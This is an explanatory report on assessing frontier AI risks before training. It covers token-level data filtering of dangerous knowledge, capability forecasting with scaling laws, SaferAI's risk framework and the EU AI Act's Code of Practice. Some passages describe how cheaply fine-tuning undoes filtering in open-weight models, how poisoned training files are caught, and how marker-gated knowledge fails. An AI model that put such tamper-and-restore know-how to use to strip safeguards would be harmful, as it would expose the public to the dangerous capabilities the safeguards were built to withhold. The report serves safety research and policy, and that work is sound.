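Studies published in 2026 support the finding that filtering works, but they disagree about how long the protection lasts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, so that a long article with one medical paragraph could stay in the dataset. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, this did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than removing whole documents.

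Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and did not get noticeably worse at other subjects.

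Filtering looks less durable when measured by the cost of undoing it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, and the models became worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good at others. As in the medical experiments, larger models lost more performance. But fine-tuning on the missing data restored it for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

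Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in Deep Ignorance would also cost less than $100, if the attacker already had suitable data. The original result still holds, because later safeguards are even cheaper to remove, but the estimate changes what an assessor should conclude from it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that their attack was small in absolute terms, and they expected good data to be the main obstacle. Creating the datasets and questions for the benchmark cost over $200,000, but for proteins, most of the relevant data is already public. Filtering may therefore protect better against some dangers than others, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the data or the models.

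*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title partly on experiments with the Deep Ignorance models. Withstanding one set of attacks doesn't prove that a model will withstand others.

Researchers have tried to improve on deletion. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on false biology as well as filtering out real biology, and found no convincing benefit. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by repeatedly pushing the model away from unwanted knowledge during pretraining. With medicine again as the stand-in, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. The model had one billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

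Developers can also keep the knowledge available to legitimate scientists. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes training a model to use sensitive knowledge only after a special marker, which the company's software can insert for approved users. This avoids some of the harm to science, but it is poorly suited to a model with public weights because anyone who runs the model can insert the marker.

### What a developer can do only before training

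| Problem | Before or during training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or private items | Delete them from the dataset | Filter outputs, withdraw the model or train it again |
| Missing or badly represented groups | Collect more data and correct the filters | Train further on new data, with less certain results |
| Poisoned files | Reject files that fail a check | Test for strange behaviour, without knowing what triggers it |
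| Dangerous knowledge | Filter it out or suppress it | Train the model to refuse, and monitor its users |
| Dangerous information in a prompt or search result | Little effect | Restrict search tools and train the model not to use the information |

A developer can do something about most of these problems after training, but whether the fix lasts depends on who controls the weights. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add refusals and monitoring and keep improving them. Users of a model with public weights can remove such protections, so a developer that might publish the weights should decide before pretraining whether to filter the data.

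Data used in later training needs its own review. Deep Ignorance filtered the final training phase as well as the main one because scientific papers were more common in the final phase. A developer that filters its pretraining data and then fine-tunes on an unchecked collection of laboratory manuals could reintroduce much of the material it removed.

A data review also needs a decision threshold. For illegal images, the developer could require that no matches with the child-protection lists remain when training starts. For dangerous knowledge, it could train small models on the filtered data and set limits for their performance in sensitive biology and for the drop in their performance in ordinary medicine. If the models exceeded either limit, the developer would change the filter before starting the full run.

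Small models may be too weak for this test, though. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models did so badly on medical exams, even without filtering, that the scores couldn't be used to judge the filter. A developer may find no dangerous knowledge in a small trial model and still find plenty in the full-size one, so it has to predict what the larger model will be able to do before deciding how strictly to filter.

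## Forecasting a model's abilities before training: GPT-4 and later attempts

Unlike the hospital's model for ranking patients, a general-purpose model has no single job, so assessors can't work out most of its likely harms from its purpose and have to rely on a forecast of its abilities. If the forecast misses an ability, they will probably overlook the harms that come with it, and the developer won't have safeguards against them ready.

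In the best-known public attempt, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted two measures of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. Later researchers have had mixed results, especially when predicting scores on individual tasks.

### Extrapolating from small models

During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. Its loss measures how poorly it does this. A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%, compared with about 20% at a loss of 1.6.

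Loss tends to fall smoothly as training compute grows, and a formula that describes this fall is called a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the one it used:

L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c

Here C is the training compute and L is the final loss. The developer estimates a, b and c from small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict every word of a text.

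Suppose a developer trains three small models, each with 100 times the compute of the one before.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | Loss | Loss above c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 100,000,000 (planned model) | 1.625 (forecast) | 0.125 (forecast) |

The three measured losses fit the formula with a = 2, b = −0.15 and c = 1.5. Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss above 1.5. That part is 0.5 for the largest trial model. The planned model uses 10,000 times as much compute, which halves it twice, so the forecast loss is 1.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4 = 1.625.

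Extrapolation magnifies small measurement errors. If the third model's loss had been 2.05 instead of 2.00, the same calculation would give a forecast of 1.76, a change of 0.13.

Forecasts have larger errors when the small models are poorly trained. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried many combinations of training settings, such as how quickly a model adjusts its weights. With only four or 16 combinations per model size, they could not find a reliable scaling law. With 64 they could estimate one imprecisely, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. Anyone reviewing a forecast should therefore ask how thoroughly the developer tuned the trial models.

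### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data. It fitted a formula to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI made it shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, so it was a fair test of the method but came too late to inform the decision to begin training.

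The second prediction was GPT-4's pass rate, the share of attempts that produce working code, on a set of programming problems called HumanEval. OpenAI based its predictions on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It recorded them before GPT-4's training finished, using only information available before the training started. It divided the problems into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The published forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

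OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Very low pass rates are difficult to estimate, so it used only problems that every trial model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. This is a serious limitation for a risk assessment, because the most worrying abilities may be ones that small models don't have at all, and a developer can't extrapolate from pass rates that are all zero.

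On another task, Hindsight Neglect, the trend among smaller models went in the wrong direction. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its result. Suppose a woman pays $5 for a 90% chance of winning $100, and loses. The bet was still good, because it was worth $85 on average after the cost. The worked examples in the prompt are misleading, though their answers are correct. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models at first did about as well as guessing, then did worse than guessing at around 10<sup>22</sup> operations of training compute.

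GPT-4 reversed that trend, so someone extending it would have wrongly expected the model to do badly. Better judgement about bets is harmless, but a similar reversal in a dangerous skill could leave a developer unprepared.

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. It said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same. If developers published dated forecasts, outsiders could compare them with the finished models' performance and learn how much error to expect in later forecasts.

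### How often forecasts of task scores hold

An assessor can't tell from a loss of 1.6 whether a model could help someone attack a power station. The developer also has to predict scores on particular tasks from loss or compute, which is less reliable than predicting the loss itself.

Averages are easier to predict than individual scores. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicts average performance over many tasks from loss but leaves individual tasks to future work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined that study's 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

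Experimental details can also change the trend. Scores on one set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, although both used models trained on the same body of web text. The studies differed in model design, question format and the number of answer choices.

The 39% figure covers only one kind of forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho were looking for a simple relationship that becomes a straight line after a mathematical adjustment. Other researchers have fitted S-shaped curves to accuracy, which can describe a slow start followed by a rapid rise. But fitting such a curve afterwards is much easier than predicting from its flat beginning where the rise will start.

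Researchers at Apple had more success with short extrapolations. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting loss. They used the formula −log Q = A/C<sup>α</sup>, where Q is accuracy adjusted for guessing, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each test. On 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the forecasts were off by an average of two percentage points. The largest average error was 5.6 points, for school mathematics problems.

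The models in that test took at most 6.7 times as much compute to train as the largest model used to make the forecast. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the curves without scores less than five points above guessing, because those scores were too erratic. As with GPT-4, the method worked for abilities that the smaller models already had.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used models of many sizes from a public series to predict how well the model in the series trained with the most compute would solve school mathematics problems. Forecasts based on compute became reliable only when they drew on at least one model trained with at least about 1/100 of that model's compute.

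Reliable forecasts can therefore be expensive. Suppose the main run will cost $300 million and cost is proportional to compute. A trial model at 1/1,000 of the compute costs $300,000, one at 1/100 costs $3 million, and one at 1/6.7 costs about $45 million. A developer can save money by reusing its previous large model as one of the trial models, if the new model's design and data are similar.

Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were pretrained on the same data, even if their designs differ. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), however, cites a study in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. Either way, a developer that changes its data after making a forecast should make a new one. Deep Ignorance's biology filter, for example, barely affected the models' general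 scores but greatly reduced their knowledge of sensitive biology.

A developer can also base a forecast on other companies' models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) describes a method that predicts performance after later training from standard test scores of several model families. The developer doesn't have to pay to train a new series of small models, but the forecast may be wrong for a model that differs greatly from all of them.

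All these studies predicted ordinary skills. Dangerous ones may be harder to forecast because an attack often requires several abilities at once, and forecasting each ability separately may not show when a model can use them together. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities. They recommend that developers look specifically for unwanted changes that come with scale and repeat the tests at regular intervals during training.

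### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the results of small models. They listed 137 examples. Critics replied that many of the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews the dispute.

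The critics' argument is easiest to see with a ten-step task in which a model must get every step right and has the same chance of success at each one.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

When researchers record only whether a model finishes a task, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises rapidly, even if scoring each step would show steady progress. The jump is partly a result of the scoring, but it still matters in practice because the harm can depend on whether the model finishes the task, as it does when the task is breaking into a company's network.

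Assessors can use this by dividing a dangerous task into steps and forecasting each one. They can also give a small model thousands of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries would usually score zero on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the developer can measure the 0.1% success rate and see whether it rises with scale.

Some jumps in ability remain even with better scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly with different random seeds, which determine chance elements such as a model's starting weights. On some tasks the results fell into two groups, with some models learning the skill and others failing, even when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss.

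Suppose a developer trains ten small models of the same size. Two score 90% and eight score 10%, for an average of 26%. At a larger size, five score 90% and five score 10%, so the average rises to 50%. Every model scores either 10% or 90%, even though the averages suggest gradual improvement. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so forecasting a 50% chance that the model will have the skill would be more accurate than forecasting a score of 50%.

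Averaging over easy and hard questions can also hide changes. Berti and colleagues describe cases where performance improves with scale on one group and gets worse on the other, so the overall score appears flat. A developer should therefore report results for each level of difficulty, especially the hardest, along with the average.

### Later training and extra computing power

In 2023, a forecast of the pretrained model's abilities could cover most of what the finished model would be able to do on some tests. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the company used human feedback to adjust its behaviour. Training after pretraining now adds much more ability, so it is no longer safe to assume that such a forecast covers most of what the finished model can do.

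Before a large RL run, the developer can make a new forecast, with the advantage that it can test the pretrained model and try short RL runs first. *Universal scaling law* (2026) notes that researchers have found S-shaped relationships between training scale and test accuracy in both RL and pretraining. But a curve from the earlier runs may no longer apply if the developer adds new kinds of tasks halfway through.

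Users can also get more out of a finished model by giving it more computing power. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a working attack on a piece of software, and each attempt is independent. With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, and one is enough for an attacker who can check automatically whether an attack works. A forecast of 1%, which is correct for a single attempt, therefore greatly understates the chance of success for an attacker who can make 100.

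Schaeffer and colleagues found that pass rates improved more steeply with training compute when they allowed more attempts per problem. For 10,000 attempts, reliable forecasts needed a trial model with about 1/30 of the target model's compute, compared with 1/100 for fewer attempts. Krajewski and colleagues combined training compute and the number of attempts in one formula for coding problems, and its forecasts were off by about three points on average.

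A useful forecast therefore has to specify how many attempts users can make, how long the model can work on each one, and which tools and documents it has. Developers can't anticipate every improvement users will make after release, but they can at least forecast for a well-funded attacker as well as an ordinary user.

### What experts think of assessing risk before development

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts about 27 ways to reduce the risks of the largest models. One was a "pre-development risk assessment", which they defined as a comprehensive assessment, based on forecast capabilities, to inform important decisions before a new model is trained.

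Of the 303 experts invited, 76 (25%) completed the survey. The respondents specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They rated how well each measure would reduce four kinds of harm, then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

The eight priority measures that the researchers selected from these answers included assessment before release but not assessment before development. Between 70% and 86% of experts, depending on the kind of harm, agreed that assessment before release would reduce risk. At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible, including assessment before development.

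The written comments help explain the lower priority. Several experts doubted that anyone could forecast capabilities accurately enough, or predict specific harms before training. Many still thought an early assessment could be good practice, because it might reveal emerging capabilities and influence the design. Several considered it particularly useful for weapons and critical infrastructure, and some thought it would work better than an assessment after release.

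Some experts also feared "security theatre" or "assessment-washing", in which a company uses the document to look responsible without changing its plans. Several worried that companies might cite an assessment to justify training a dangerous model. Others thought assessments would slow innovation or favour large firms that can afford compliance staff. Many said an assessment's value would depend on who carried it out and what data they could see, and several wanted independent experts or government involved. Some wanted social scientists and economists to take part.

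The fear of assessment-washing is reasonable because a forecast involves so many choices. A company that wants to go ahead with training can pick an easy test, allow the model one attempt per problem and report an average. This would be harder if an outside reviewer chose the tests and the company had to record its forecast before seeing the results.

The survey probably overstates how well the measures would work in practice. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered, so the survey may have missed practical difficulties. The researchers also didn't ask experts to weigh the costs, so an expert who agreed that a measure would reduce risk may not have wanted governments to require it.

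### SaferAI's proposal for turning a forecast into a decision

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a way for a developer to decide in advance how a forecast will affect its plans. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage risks from AI.

The developer first sets a risk tolerance, or risk threshold, such as a 1% chance per year of a certain amount of damage. It then builds risk models, which describe step by step how an ability could lead to harm. From these it derives key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous the model is, usually by its score on a test, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. Each level of a risk indicator has a required level of a control indicator. If the developer can't reach the required level of control, it must pause development until it can.

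Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a developer must have level 3 security, on a published scale of protection against model theft, if its model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. This requirement is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They note that such numerical links between capability and risk are still difficult to establish.

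The following hypothetical example uses the same tolerance to show where the difficulty lies. Suppose a company is planning a model that criminals might use for cyberattacks.

| Step | Invented figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Planned model's score on a hacking test | 60% | Extrapolation from trial models |
| Criminal groups that try to use it for a major attack | 20 a year | Expert judgement, informed by crime reports |
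| Chance that a model with this score lets a group carry out an attack it could not otherwise manage | 5% | Expert judgement |
| Chance that such an attack does at least $500 million in damage | 10% | Past attacks and expert judgement |

Without safeguards, the company should expect 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1 such attacks a year, or one every ten years, which is about ten times the tolerance. To bring the risk below 1% a year, the safeguards have to stop more than 90% of the groups, so this is the required control level.

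The company then has testers attack the safeguards on its current model, and the safeguards stop only 80% of the attacks. If that rate also held for real criminals using the new model, the risk would be 20 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.02, or about 2% a year. Under the framework, the company can't start the run and improve the safeguards later, but it can strengthen them first or plan a weaker model with a lower forecast score.

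In this calculation, only the trial models' scores and the 80% come from tests. Using them still requires assuming that the trend will continue and that criminals will behave like the testers. The other numbers are largely judgement. If the three figures below the test score are each three times too low, the true risk is 27 times the estimate.

Campos and colleagues suggest using a Delphi survey, in which experts give separate estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. For example, experts could judge which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of success by ten percentage points. Those tasks would then become the test. This makes the judgement explicit and easier to challenge, but the experts could still share a mistaken assumption.

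If the forecast is wrong, the company also needs different safeguards. Suppose the finished model scores 75% instead of 60%, and the experts think this raises the chance of enabling an attack from 5% to 15%. The safeguards must then stop about 97% of the groups. The company should therefore prepare for the upper end of its forecast and test the model during training, so it learns of the error before the run ends.

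The calculation leaves out some people and routes to harm. An attack on a small hospital could delay operations and kill patients while costing far less than $500 million, so the company needs a separate limit for deaths. The calculation also doesn't cover theft of the model's weights. Security against theft can take a long time to build, which is one reason Campos and colleagues want most of this work done before the final training run. They also expect less commercial pressure at that stage than shortly before a release.

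They think developers of very capable models will eventually need positive evidence that a model won't cause harm, because tests will no longer be able to show that it lacks the ability. In early 2025, no method could provide strong guarantees of this kind for large language models.

The framework separates roles to reduce the danger of assessment-washing. Senior managers make the decisions, a chief risk officer challenges them, and independent auditors check the process. Campos and colleagues believe regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation. When they published the framework, no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance for itself.

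## The European Union's rules for the largest models

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Some duties begin before the model exists. A developer has to estimate how much compute a planned training run will use and, if the estimate is high enough, notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. But the developer can leave its only full risk assessment until shortly before release.

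### Which models the rules cover

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which EU law defines as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before training it, so the law also presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP meets this condition. The Commission can add a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

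According to the European Commission, Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by attacking it, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from its development. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware.

The developer must assess risk throughout the model's "lifecycle". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the lifecycle as beginning at the start of the large pretraining run and including any later training by the same company, such as reinforcement learning.

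The guidelines bring pretraining under the rules, but they leave out planning, data collection and small trial models, the stages when a developer can change the most. They also don't bind the courts. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release, and lawyers disagree about how much that exempts.

### Estimating the compute

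Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or after the developer learns that it will. Companies allocate their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the large run starts. For a common type of language model, they can use this formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

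Take a planned model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This is 3.6 times the threshold. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so the true figure could be from about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The company has to notify even at the low end of that range, and it reports the estimate to two significant figures and explains its method.

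The company could instead multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. For 25,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 42 days, the answer is again 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Developers may choose either method. If the Commission asked for both, it could spot a company that had understated the size of its model or the length of its run.

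Estimates near the threshold are harder to handle. A model with 100 billion parameters and the same 15 trillion tokens needs 9.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for pretraining, just under the threshold. If the company then uses 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over it. The Commission therefore expects developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute and to notify it as soon as they can foresee crossing the threshold.

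| Activity | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other changes to the weights | Yes |
| Generating private artificial training data | Yes, including data the developer throws away |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the new one starts from | Yes |
| Training a larger model that a smaller one learns to imitate | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
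| Testing the model | No |

The fourth row matters because a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability by being trained on its outputs. Such a model might be dangerous even if its training used fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, and the Commission would then have to designate it individually.

A company above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class. It may submit test scores forecast from smaller models as evidence, so a forecast like the one OpenAI made for GPT-4 can have legal consequences. The company has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The company can't argue that its safeguards will remove the risk, because the classification depends on the model's capabilities before mitigation.

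This gives companies a reason to make low forecasts. The Commission can reverse its decision if the information was substantially incomplete or misleading, but the company may have finished training by then.

### Following the Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties in general terms, and most developers can turn to a voluntary Code of Practice for the details. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission and finished it in July 2025. In the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

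If the company with the 400-billion-parameter model has signed, it needs a safety framework that describes how it will assess risk, who is responsible, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. The company must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

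During development, the company runs "lighter-touch" tests at trigger points it has chosen in advance. It might test the model each time training uses another fifth of the planned compute, before giving more staff access to it, and before connecting it to the internet. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full scientific standards. If the results are worrying, the company should assess the model more thoroughly.

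The full assessment has four steps:

1. The company identifies the risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It looks for others among risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk that it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.
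2. It analyses each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If the risk isn't acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

For the third step, the company uses risk tiers, which are mostly capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and for each risk at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company also adds a safety margin, because testers may miss some of what a model can do and users may get around the safeguards.

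For example, a company might set a tier at 50% on a test of hacking skills and use a margin of ten points. A model that scores 43% is within the margin, so the company would treat it as having reached the tier and would need the stronger safeguards. The Code sets neither number, so a company could choose a harder test or a margin of two points if it could justify its choice to the AI Office. The drafters suggest considering how accurate similar assessments have been, so a company that had underestimated its last two models should use a wider margin.

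Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with "the development", release or use of the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it has to act before going further. The measure therefore sets a decision threshold, which Canada's questionnaire and Stanford's panel lack, although each company defines "acceptable" for itself.

Before release, the company puts its reasoning and results into a Model Report for the AI Office. The company has to explain why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion and how it decided to proceed. A company acting in good faith can submit the complete report up to 15 business days late if it provides a shorter version at once.

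### The gap before training

Measure 4.2 mentions development, but the Code requires the full assessment only "before placing the model on the market". This timetable for the invented company uses the latest dates the rules allow.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company estimates 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 1 | Pretraining starts |
| 14 | Deadline for notifying the Commission |
| 42 | Deadline for approving the framework |
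| 90 | Pretraining ends |
| 200 | The company has completed the full assessment and releases the model |

The company has done almost half of the pretraining by the time it has to approve its framework. It could have run a few quick tests by then, but it did not have to write down before pretraining began what the model was likely to be able to do, who could be harmed, or what finding would stop the run.

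The timetable is a worst case. A company that settled its plans months earlier already knew it would cross the threshold, so its two weeks began then. An established developer should also have a framework from its previous model, including the estimate of when a model will exceed the highest tier yet reached. The previous Model Report also has to describe how more advanced models may differ over the next six months. Together, the two documents come close to a forecast for the next model, but they cover the company's general plans and don't require a decision about a particular run.

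The delay also affects which mitigations are practical. One of the Code's examples is filtering the training data. But if a company learns only from the full assessment that its model can provide too much information about dangerous biology, it will probably train the model to refuse such questions rather than filter the data and repeat pretraining.

Measure 4.2 also has less force during training than its wording suggests. A company must find the risks acceptable before proceeding with development, but it bases that finding on the full assessment's analysis, which it may not have done yet. The measure lists withholding, restricting or recalling the model, adding safeguards and assessing again as responses. It doesn't list pausing a training run, although the general rule seems to require a pause if the risk is already unacceptable.

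There is a reasonable case for waiting, since many of the required tests need a model and the company would have to redo an assessment based on forecasts. But the Commission could ask for a much shorter document with the compute estimate, such as two pages listing the expected scores on tests for the four mandatory risks, the data the company has filtered, and the result that would make it pause. The company should already have most of this information from its trial models.

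### What earlier drafts required

The experts published three drafts before the final Code, and the third, from March 2025, was somewhat stricter about training than the final version. It required developers to set milestones before training started, such as every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, and to assess risks at each one. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. In the final version, the milestones became trigger points, where lighter tests are enough. Even the third draft didn't require a full assessment before pretraining.

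The second draft, from December 2024, was stricter about harm to particular groups, requiring every developer to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft moved this risk to a list of additional risks to consider. The final Code restored part of the duty by requiring developers to draw on examples that include discrimination and privacy when they look for systemic risks. They can still conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of their model, which they can't do for cyberattacks.

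Cost is one likely reason for the lighter checks. The final text matches the depth of an assessment to the risk and lets developers reuse earlier work that is still valid. Companies had complained about the burden throughout the drafting, and their pressure may also have contributed. A common argument about discrimination was that it depends mainly on how somebody uses a model. That is partly true, but the same could be said of cyberattacks.

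### The people an assessment can miss

A developer has to gather background information about each systemic risk, "using methods such as" web searches, reviews of training data, forecasts of general trends and interviews with experts. The last of the eight listed methods covers surveys, community consultations and similar research into a model's effects on people, "including vulnerable groups". These methods are only examples, so a company could rely on web searches and expert interviews and never speak to anyone its model might harm. In Canada, a department must at least state in its questionnaire whether it has consulted the people most affected.

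Reviewing the training data is optional in the same way. The example given is checking for signs of tampering, and nothing on the list concerns people missing from the data. The Act separately requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, but the developer can write it after training.

The definition of systemic risk can also exclude some people. Suppose hospitals across Europe use a general-purpose model to help rank emergency patients, and it underrates chest pain in women because its training texts did. An older, weaker model would make the same mistake. The developer could therefore argue that the risk isn't systemic, because one essential characteristic of a systemic risk is that it's specific to the most advanced capabilities. Samwald and colleagues list discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, so the AI Office could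 disagree, and the women's protection would depend on a legal argument in which they had no part.

Other European laws fill some of this gap. The General Data Protection Regulation, which governed Meta's plan to train on Europeans' posts, protects people whose data a developer uses. The AI Act also requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that this duty applies from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template until mid-January.

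The organisation has to complete this assessment before it starts using the system, but somebody else will have trained the model long before then. A hospital that discovers the problem with chest pain can refuse to use the model or tell nurses to check its rankings, but it can't change the training texts and may not know what they were.

### Objections from industry and civil society

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. Other companies had complained during the drafting that detailed reporting would slow releases and take staff away from safety work.

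The rules address the complaint about burden in several ways. The strictest duties apply only to models that exceed a very high compute threshold or that the Commission designates. Another company that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Small developers can write shorter reports, and a model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed needs less testing. Estimating the compute takes a few lines of arithmetic.

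The full assessment is much more work, because the tests have to be at least state of the art and outside evaluators often have to take part. For a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, the assessment is probably a small part of the total expense, but delays may cost more than the tests. The complaint is strongest when it concerns uncertainty, because the Code uses terms such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" throughout, and a company can't be sure that the AI Office will interpret them as it does. More precise rules would reduce this uncertainty but leave companies less freedom, which they also complained about.

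Civil-society groups, by contrast, objected to the weaker treatment of discrimination and other rights. They argued that the four mandatory risks are mostly about catastrophes, while people already experience unfair treatment. Defenders of the Code can reply that a developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model and that the organisations using it have their own duties. This is a good reason for developers not to do the whole rights assessment, but it doesn't justify leaving consultation optional during the only period when anyone can change the training data.

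Another concern is that nobody checks what developers report. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including compute figures and test results. For a planned run, compute is easier to check than test results, since inspectors could compare the estimate with the number of chips and the dates of the run.

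### How signatories have applied it

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

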